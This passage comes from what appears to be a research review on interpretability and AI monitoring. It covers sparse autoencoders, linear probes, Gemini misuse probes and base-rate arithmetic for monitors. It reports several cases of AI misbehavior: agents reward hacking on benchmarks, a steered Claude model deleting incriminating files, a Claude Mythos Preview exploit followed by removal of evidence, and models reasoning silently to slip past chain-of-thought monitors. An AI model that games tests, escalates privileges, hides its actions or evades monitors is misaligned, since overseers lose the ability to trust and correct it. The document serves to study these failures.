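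Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship program at Anthropic, revisited the three original objections and looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, which looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. The automatic description by Choi and colleagues, based on when the neuron is active, does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still add unrelated concepts at different times. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third objection still partly holds. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,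 but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

Responses to Cammarata's essay were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Potts's objection applies less to the companion study, which tested its claims with measurements. Hilton's is a stronger objection to that study, because a model made of legible neurons could still combine them in ways that nobody can follow.

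In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) responds to both Goodfire pieces by noting that researchers wanted to explain and anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations. A small average rise in loss is a poor guide to such cases, because a weak activation that rarely matters could matter in the situation a safety evaluator worries about.

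### Whether two SAEs find the same features

Regnault's test is easy to apply to SAEs. If they reveal a model's own concepts, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Lin and Liu cite a study by Leask and colleagues in which a smaller SAE lacked about a third of a larger one's features, though this might show only that the smaller one is incomplete. But changing only the random starting point also produces substantially different features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

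Ghosh and colleagues examined how reproducibility depends on training data. They trained four SAE designs on three language models, using activations from 5 to 500 million tokens, and compared the smaller runs with the 500-million-token one. To compare two dictionaries, they looked for the one-to-one pairing P that maximizes

Σⱼ cos(dⱼ, d′_P(j)),

where dⱼ is the direction of entry j in one SAE and d′_P(j) is the direction of its partner in the other. They did this separately for the directions that the encoder detects and those that the decoder writes. Two entries can be each other's best available partner and still point in quite different directions, so strictly matched features have to be closely aligned as well.

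For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched those of a reference SAE after 5 million training tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction at the smaller sizes was close to the 500-million-token result. Finding a single feature for a given concept also worked about as well, and automatic interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. An SAE can therefore score well on standard tests even when most of its features don't match the reference. The matching figures are limited by the choice of reference, which is no more certain to be correct than the other SAEs.

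SAEs that disagree on individual features still have some structure in common. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across runs and even across models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little information and cluster in the same low-dimensional regions from run to run. SAEs may therefore agree on a region of activation space but divide it into different features. If so, older findings that a region affects the output are safer than findings that the model has a specific named feature.

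### What took over from SAEs

Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research in 2025, before much of this was known, partly because of its poor results on detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but kept them as a tool. The team planned instead to compare models before and after training, and to study models trained to deceive and models that reason at length.

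Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed what the probing results showed. He argued that even a perfect decomposition of a model's activations might not produce probes that generalize better to new data, and that when a simple classifier does better, the better conclusion may be that the task doesn't need interpretability. A DeepMind researcher replied that the decision was also based on failures at other tasks, known flaws in SAEs and the scarcity of convincing successes. Marks is right that an SAE's features aren't false just because another method does better on a task. But DeepMind was deciding where to spend its time, and its decision was justified because years of work had produced few advantages.

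No single method replaced SAEs. Transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLPs used in attribution graphs, describe a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes an activation at one point. Activation verbalizers partly replaced SAEs for describing activations in words, although their output contains many false statements. Anthropic now presents natural language autoencoders prominently among its methods. SAE research has also continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called SAEs a valuable tool and introduced a new variant.

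In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing main goal of fully understanding neural networks through their parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words, trace the causes of unwanted behavior, and study how training generalizes. It also studies model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

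Lindsey's reasons for changing priorities have little to do with the accuracy of older methods. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what drove them. Such a change shows which questions have become urgent, but it is not a reason to discard earlier findings about circuits or features, or evidence that the newer methods answer their questions correctly.

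### Why the linear probe lasted

Researchers used linear probes to study grammar in language models well before they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on those models. They now use much the same probes to look for harmful requests, deception and awareness of being tested.

One reason is that linear probes take much less compute than SAEs. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights and a constant. An SAE with 65,536 entries has about 300 million weights, because each entry needs one direction for detection and another for reconstruction. Smith and colleagues emphasized that linear probes were effective and took little compute, and expected them to be useful for monitoring advanced models.

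An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain more information than it does, and in practice they contain less. A classifier built on them can therefore beat an ordinary probe only if the SAE puts the information in a form that is easier to learn from or generalizes better. Kantamneni and colleagues could generally match the apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. Contrast-Consistent Search was meant to remove the need for labels, but without them it often found whatever feature was most prominent.

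Probes also remained in use because researchers drew narrower conclusions from them. Early studies often treated high accuracy as evidence of what a model had learned. Tests with random labels, random networks and ablation showed that the same accuracy can come from the probe, the word vectors or information that the model does not use. Many of the old measurements still hold, but they support weaker conclusions. Unlike most interpretability methods, probes can also be scored on new labeled examples without relying on anyone's judgment of an explanation.

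Researchers therefore kept using probes mainly as detectors. Marks argues that a probe should not count as an interpretability method if researchers use it only to classify and ignore the direction it finds. Probes also need labeled examples of a property that someone has already thought of, so researchers look for new properties with SAEs and other methods that work without labels.

### Conditions for a justified replacement

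These cases suggest four conditions for replacing a method. The new method should beat the old one on the same task, with the old one tested in its best available form. Neurons did much worse than SAEs until Arora and colleagues used the right numbers and a better estimate of importance. If researchers had made that comparison in 2023, they might have had less reason to give up on neurons.

Researchers should also recheck the old findings and either recover them or explain what was wrong. Arora and colleagues recovered a result from attribution graphs, and Shone and Dunlap explained why a neuron that adds "John" had looked like a mixture. An old finding isn't refuted just because its method has gone out of use, but if nobody has rechecked it, researchers shouldn't cite it as though the new method supported it.

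New methods need new negative controls because they can fail in different ways. Training probes on random labels showed that a probe could memorize, but this control could not show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce convincing features from random networks. When neurons appear interpretable, researchers can compare them with random directions in the same network to test whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions, and with neurons in an untrained network to test whether their descriptions reflect anything learned in training.

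Finally, researchers should state the drawbacks of the change, including anything the old method could do that the new one cannot. SAEs require training and leave part of the activation unexplained. Using neurons avoids both problems, but a description of a neuron's strong activations leaves out the weak ones. Researchers who return to linear probes lose the chance to find something nobody had thought to label.

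Replacing a method can be simple, as a small example from Anthropic shows. The Jacobian lens estimates which concepts an activation represents by averaging the effects of small changes in the activation on the output across many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens and another improved version. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so researchers can substitute it directly for the original when they repeat earlier studies. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, and the earlier studies still need to be rerun.

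## How far to rely on an unfinished method

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, or whether to block a request, before anyone has finished validating the methods that could inform the decision. Some therefore use methods with known limits or incomplete validation as interim tools. Whether this is reasonable depends on the decision as well as the method, because a wrong answer can do much more harm if nobody checks it before acting on it.

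### What each use requires

Generating hypotheses is the least demanding use. A researcher puzzled by a model's behavior can read the SAE features that were active, pick out a possible cause and test it by editing the prompt. A wrong suggestion wastes only one test, so the method just has to produce good ideas often enough to justify the effort, and more often than sources that take less work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda rates SAEs highly for this use.

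Using a probe to choose cases for review requires measured error rates, but not an understanding of why the probe works. For example, a company may have a million conversations and enough staff to read only a thousand. It can use a probe to choose the thousand if it has measured, on data like its own, how many bad cases the probe misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

An investigator who reports that a model misbehaved because it thought it was in a test is making a causal claim. The evidence has to rule out the most likely alternative explanations, and it should come from more than one method. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other interpretability techniques and varied the prompts to check what the NLA descriptions suggested. Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons.

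Using a method to certify that a model is safe requires the most validation. The developer has to show that the method would have found every kind of problem that matters, had it been present in that particular model. No current method has been shown to do this. One Anthropic risk assessment lists exploratory interpretability investigations as evidence alongside tests of the model's ability to sabotage work and exercises with model organisms. Nanda thinks the field has focused too narrowly on reverse-engineering a model fully enough to rule out deception. He thinks explaining a suspicious act after it has happened is more tractable. For example, if a model puts a security hole in monitoring code, people need to know whether it was confused before they can respond properly.

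### When bad cases are rare

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are bad, and that a probe catches 95% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If π is the share of conversations that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

The probe catches 95 of the 100 bad conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. About 8.7% of its flags (95 of roughly 1,095) are therefore correct.

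The same probe would look nearly perfect on a test set in which half the conversations are bad, because 99.9% of its flags there would be correct. When bad conversations are rare, only 8.7% of its flags are correct. Catching every bad conversation would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

Showing that a probe's false-alarm rate is very low takes a lot of data. A probe with a true rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 harmless conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, developers need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

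If a company suspended accounts based on these flags alone, it would suspend ten or eleven innocent users for each guilty one. The probe can still be a good first filter before a check that takes more compute. It reduces a million conversations to about 1,095 and keeps 95 of the 100 bad ones, so the share of bad conversations rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12. Suppose a language model then reviews the flagged conversations, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 86 bad conversations and 10 harmless ones, so roughly 90% of the final flags would be right. If running the probe on a conversation takes a ten-thousandth of the compute of a review, the whole process takes about as much compute as 1,200 reviews instead of a million.

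The second check cannot recover the five bad conversations that the probe missed. It may also make more mistakes than its usual error rate suggests, because harmless conversations that fool the probe may be unusually hard for any reviewer to judge. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, only about 30% of the final flags would be right. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company uses activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, beneath a reviewing model, AI investigators and people.

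### When a method finds nothing

A different calculation applies when a developer wants reassurance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that a method finds 60% of such problems and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 have a problem. The method finds it in 120 of them and misses it in 80. The other 800 models also get a clean result, so 80 of the 880 clean results are wrong, or about 9%. With p as the prior chance of a problem and d as the detection rate,

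chance of a problem after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The search has cut the risk by just over half, which is useful but far from proof of safety. To cut the risk from 20% to 1%, the method would have to find about 96% of such problems. The 60% detection rate in the example is close to the best tool's rate on the planted behaviors in *AuditBench*. If the method found only 30% of real problems, a clean result would leave a 15% chance that the model has one.

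A second method with the same detection rate would lower the chance from 9% to about 4% if its misses were independent of the first method's. If both methods missed the same problems, the chance would stay at 9%.

The answer also depends on the prior, which is usually a judgment. A developer who starts with a 1% chance that the problem exists ends at 0.4% after a clean result, but most of that confidence comes from the starting assumption. Because the method in this example never raises false alarms, a positive result would prove that the problem exists. The method could therefore justify delaying a release, even though a clean result could not justify approving one.

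### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize when a user asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Google used their findings when it added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the prompt, because it reads activations that Gemini already computes.

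The simplest version scores every token with a linear probe and averages the scores. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts, but 99.13% when the team put the request among large amounts of ordinary code. Averaging causes this failure. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and an average above 0 triggers the alarm. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, which triggers the alarm, but −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which does not.

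An earlier remedy takes the highest value of a running average that favors recent tokens. It missed 1.73% of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts. Among hundreds of thousands of tokens, some stretch is likely to score high by chance, as some voxels did in the salmon's brain.

The probe that the team selected for further study uses windows of 10 tokens. Within each window it learns which tokens deserve the most weight, and its final score is that of the highest window. The table compares it with the simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received written instructions for judging the prompts. All figures are error rates in percent:

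| Type of error | Linear probe, averaged | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
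| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Missed attacks, newly disguised | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The selected probe handled long prompts well although it had trained only on short ones. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Results on other unfamiliar data were mixed. The probe caught nearly all attacks that used known jailbreaks, but missed 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. It also missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, even though its training data had included such attacks.

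If 100 of a million prompts were attacks, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms, and only about 1.3% of the flags would be right. Kramár and colleagues combined the errors into one score that gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks. On this score, where lower is better, the selected probe got 2.64% and Flash got 2.04%.

Combining the probe with Flash gave better results than using either alone, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and sends the prompts in between, around 8% of the total, to Flash.

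These error rates were measured on prepared test sets, so they are not the error rates of the probes now running on Gemini. The team also warns that its techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defense. The probes are a reasonable way to decide which prompts need a closer look, but the results do not support treating an unflagged prompt as safe.

### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

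Reward hacking means getting a good score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published probes for it in September 2026. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models reward hacked in 50 to 96% of runs on three benchmarks for AI agents, depending on the model and the benchmark.

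The researchers took the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples and used it as a direction. They report that their probes generalize well beyond the training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. Cost is a large part of the argument for probes here. Agents produce far too much text for people to read, and Goodfire calls review by a second language model slow and prohibitively expensive.

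Generalizing from short artificial examples to real agent runs is a demanding test, and it counts in the probes' favor. But catching cases that another monitor misses is impressive only if the false-alarm rate is low, since a probe that flagged every run would catch them too. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common hacking is. If a probe catches 80% of the runs that involve hacking and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 94% of its flags would be correct if half of all runs involved hacking, but fewer than 2% would be if only one run in 1,000 did.

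The claim that models "know" they are reward hacking needs more evidence than detecting reward hacking does. To see what the direction represents, Goodfire looked at which internet texts activate it most. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in images to cheat. These texts discuss cheating, so the direction may represent that topic rather than a model's recognition of what it is doing. Goodfire's description of reward hacking also includes reasoning about hidden tests and recognizing an evaluation, which a model can do without cheating. The probes can still be useful for choosing which runs to inspect.

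### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 artificial scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model could use a maintenance window, when deletions would not be logged, to delete files that incriminated it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios but said it was being tested in over 80% of them. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, could not rule out that such awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

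Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one describing an AI in a test and one describing an AI talking with a user. The team steered the model away from each direction at every token, and each time it became less likely to mention that it was being tested. With some directions it also began to misbehave, in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though for most directions the rate was 1 to 5% or zero.

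As a control, the team also steered away from ten random SAE features. This reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misbehavior. The control is good for the ten chosen features, which had the same strength as the random ones, but weaker for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because their strength varied.

The experiment shows that the 0% result depended partly on internal states related to being tested. The effect occurred even when the model did not mention a test. In the incriminating files example, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test, but the steered model deleted them.

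It is less certain what the directions represent. A direction could combine awareness of testing with something like ethical behavior. Removing it would then make the model less ethical whether or not it believed it was being tested. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it less likely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behavior. The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave in such scenarios.

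The 8% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, tested in scenarios designed to tempt the model and at strengths the team had adjusted to make the effects as visible as possible. It is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The smaller increases mean little individually, because even a model with a true rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of misbehaving in none of 100 scenarios.

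The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehavior rose from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases), but it stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In an earlier version of the model, four of the SAE features only weakly predicted behavior without steering, so they account for little of the natural variation in that behavior.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Nanda's account, in which Sonnet 4.5 looked perfectly aligned because it realized when it was being tested, and steering let Anthropic test it properly again. Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less in the 100 scenarios than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11%). Anthropic therefore attributes part of the improvement to evaluation awareness and part to better behavior. It adds that the model need not have been scheming,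 since recognizing a test might simply remind it of its principles.

The experiment is strong enough to show that the perfect score overstated what the test had established, but not to certify the model. Anthropic calls for more realistic evaluations to build confidence in how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Why reliance is growing

Many developers monitor an AI agent by having another model read its actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. This works less well if the agent can do the important thinking without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

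One of the institute's measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving mathematics problems is not the same as planning something harmful. But the result shows that a lack of written steps no longer implies that a model did little reasoning.

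Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect measures, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models grow more capable.

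When models write down less of their reasoning, methods that read activations directly become more necessary, but not more accurate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Probes may also become harder to validate, because researchers often use written reasoning to establish what a model believed, as they did in one of the best tests of deception probes.

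### Retesting on each new model

An existing probe cannot run on a new model whose activations have a different length. If the length is the same but the model was trained separately, the probe's direction will usually represent something else. In either case, developers have to train a new probe, and its error rates may differ from the old one's.

An updated version of the same model is riskier in one respect, because the old probe still runs and may appear to work. Suppose the probe's scores on harmless conversations follow a bell curve, and developers have set the threshold so that 0.1% of these conversations trigger an alarm. If the update raises all these scores by half a standard deviation, the probe would raise about 4,800 false alarms per million harmless conversations instead of 1,000, even though it might still rank bad conversations above harmless ones as well as before.

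Causal results can also change between versions. When Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, misbehavior increased more than it had in the final version, and with some directions it exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. An estimate of how strongly evaluation awareness affected one version would have been wrong for the other.

Retesting means collecting labeled examples from the new model, resetting the threshold on harmless cases, measuring both error rates on unfamiliar data and repeating the negative controls. This takes fairly little work for a linear probe. An SAE or NLA has to be trained for each model before the checks can begin, which takes a lot of compute, so developers may be tempted to skip some checks.

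A change in how people use a model can require a new test even if the model stays the same. The averaged linear probe for Gemini failed when prompts became longer, although Gemini itself had not changed. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable. After either kind of change, developers can still use earlier results to choose which layers and examples to try first, but they need new error rates before they use the probe to choose which cases people will see.

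## Too much trust and too little

A method's usefulness in practice depends on the people who use it as well as on its error rates. They may accept a wrong explanation because it looks convincing, or fail to use a tool that would have helped. Controlled experiments have mostly studied misplaced trust. The best-documented case of neglect is a single incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### How explanations affect the people who use them

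Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use standard explanation tools on 1994 US census data with planted flaws. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a model that adds up one curve for each input, so they could inspect each curve. Five had SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

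To plant one flaw, the team replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Three noticed that two inputs both recorded education, and only one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. Ten recognized that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but the researchers had asked them about that directly.

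Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. Participants leaned toward deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or been shown nonsensical explanations, although experienced participants did this less. All 11 observed participants used a tool, so the study does not show that the tools made anyone worse at finding flaws.

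*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that isolated the effect of transparency. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

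People who saw the two-input formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether they could catch an error. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who could not. Judging from the test statistics, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, and 0.3 in the second, with 750.

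The likely cause was too much information. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and among them the difference essentially disappeared. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. The participants were laypeople estimating prices, but a safety auditor could easily use the same procedure by recording a judgment of a transcript before looking at any tool's output.

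### Flaws nobody has mentioned

An auditor usually doesn't know which flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this matters. They trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only a random group of the participants about possible irrelevant cues.

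Some participants saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, a gradient method. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
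|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the flawed model. The heatmaps and concept scores helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the flawed model 3, the middle of the scale, and the sound one 4. Only concept scores combined with a warning lowered the flawed model's rating to 2.

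Heatmaps also marked features that the model did not rely on. Guided Backprop had failed the random-network test, but in a separate test without users it was the best of four methods at marking a hospital tag that the model relied on. On X-rays of hands, its maps had a similarity of 0.81 to the correct explanation. When the model did not rely on the tag, the maps still had a similarity of 0.61 to an explanation that marked the tag.

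*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some of them may reveal unknown cues after all. A person would still have to notice the difference and understand what it meant.

Clinicians did not recover from a model's flaw even when explanations exposed it. In a randomized study that The Hospitalist describes, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians used a model's predictions to help them diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and 226 of them also saw explanations.

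According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations did not prevent the harm, even though they gave clinicians a visible reason to distrust the biased model.

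### What later studies add

A high rating for an explanation does not show that it improves decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies (15.7%). In one of these, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. In another, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

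Other experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians who worked alone with physicians who saw a language model's standard output, its list of possible diagnoses or its step-by-step reasoning. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* added a negative control for the clinicians by replacing the explanations in ten cases with shuffled ones without telling them.

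Safety researchers could run the same control on an auditor by replacing an activation verbalizer's descriptions with its descriptions of a different transcript. If the auditor still reached the same conclusion with the same confidence, the original descriptions probably contributed little.

AI agents now often use the tools in safety audits and, like people, they can trust a tool too much. The agent in *AuditBench* did so when it pursued false confessions.

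### Internal evidence in company audits

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit its models before release. Bazzani and Mossing describe two cases from the company's 2026 reports. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit that gave it greater privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions of its activations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not acknowledge it in its output.

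The two readings differ in how much other evidence could support them. Mythos Preview's actions show that it removed evidence of an exploit, whatever its activations contained. The NLA's output added a claim about the purpose. Concealment is a natural explanation for the removal, but the act alone does not prove it.

Nothing in Opus 4.8's prompt or output could confirm the reading. Researchers could test whether the model was trying to please a grader by steering it away from that state and checking whether its answer changes.

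Bazzani and Mossing warn that NLA descriptions often contain "significant hallucinations, which makes them difficult to rely on". A large enough search will also turn up some false positives, as in the salmon scan, so a few descriptions that mention a grader are weak evidence unless the report gives the rate of such mentions on ordinary transcripts.

These readings are good reasons to investigate a model further, and the Mythos Preview reading is stronger because it fits what the model did. But reporting them as established motives could also damage a safety team's credibility. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he wants his colleagues to tell decision-makers when an alarming demonstration isn't worrying, so that decision-makers will believe the team when something is.

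### Can interpretability show that a model is safe?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to a medical scan. He hoped researchers would be able to examine a leading model and find most of its serious problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei expected these examinations to become a key part of testing the most capable models before release.

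Nanda argued soon afterward that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Wiblin put it to him that even if researchers understood 90% of what happens in a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda still thinks that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful". Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes Nanda's description of interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", which adds value if it catches some problems that the other layers miss.

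Nanda cites ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, as a result that people read too much into. Its developers used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, but the model also answered Rome when a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

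According to Nanda, the edit added a very strong new association and left the old one in place. The same mistake could be dangerous if a developer released a model's weights believing that an edit had removed its knowledge of bioweapons. People with full control of the model could undo the suppression and recover the knowledge.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected mechanistic interpretability as a research program in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is too complex to explain through its small parts in a way that a person could understand, and that years of work have produced little of practical use. They prefer to work from the top down, with representations spread across many neurons. Their objection applies mainly to research on circuits, and less to linear probes and steering, which also use such representations.

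In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers such arguments by saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Potts argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. This is a reason to keep trying, but it does not show that current methods will work. Standard neuroscience methods gave misleading results on the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, even though it was also closed, deterministic and built by people.

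Potts concedes more on safety. He wrote in August 2025 that he could not yet point to a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, its developers noticed the problem in its behavior and fixed it through training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, they did not need to find a circuit. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

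Later that year, Anthropic reported steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. This work comes closer to the success Potts was looking for because it exposed a weakness in the behavioral tests, though it could not certify the model. Nanda's position fits this evidence best. Amodei's scan would need a known, high detection rate for problems nobody planted, and no current method has one.

### An investigation based on transcripts

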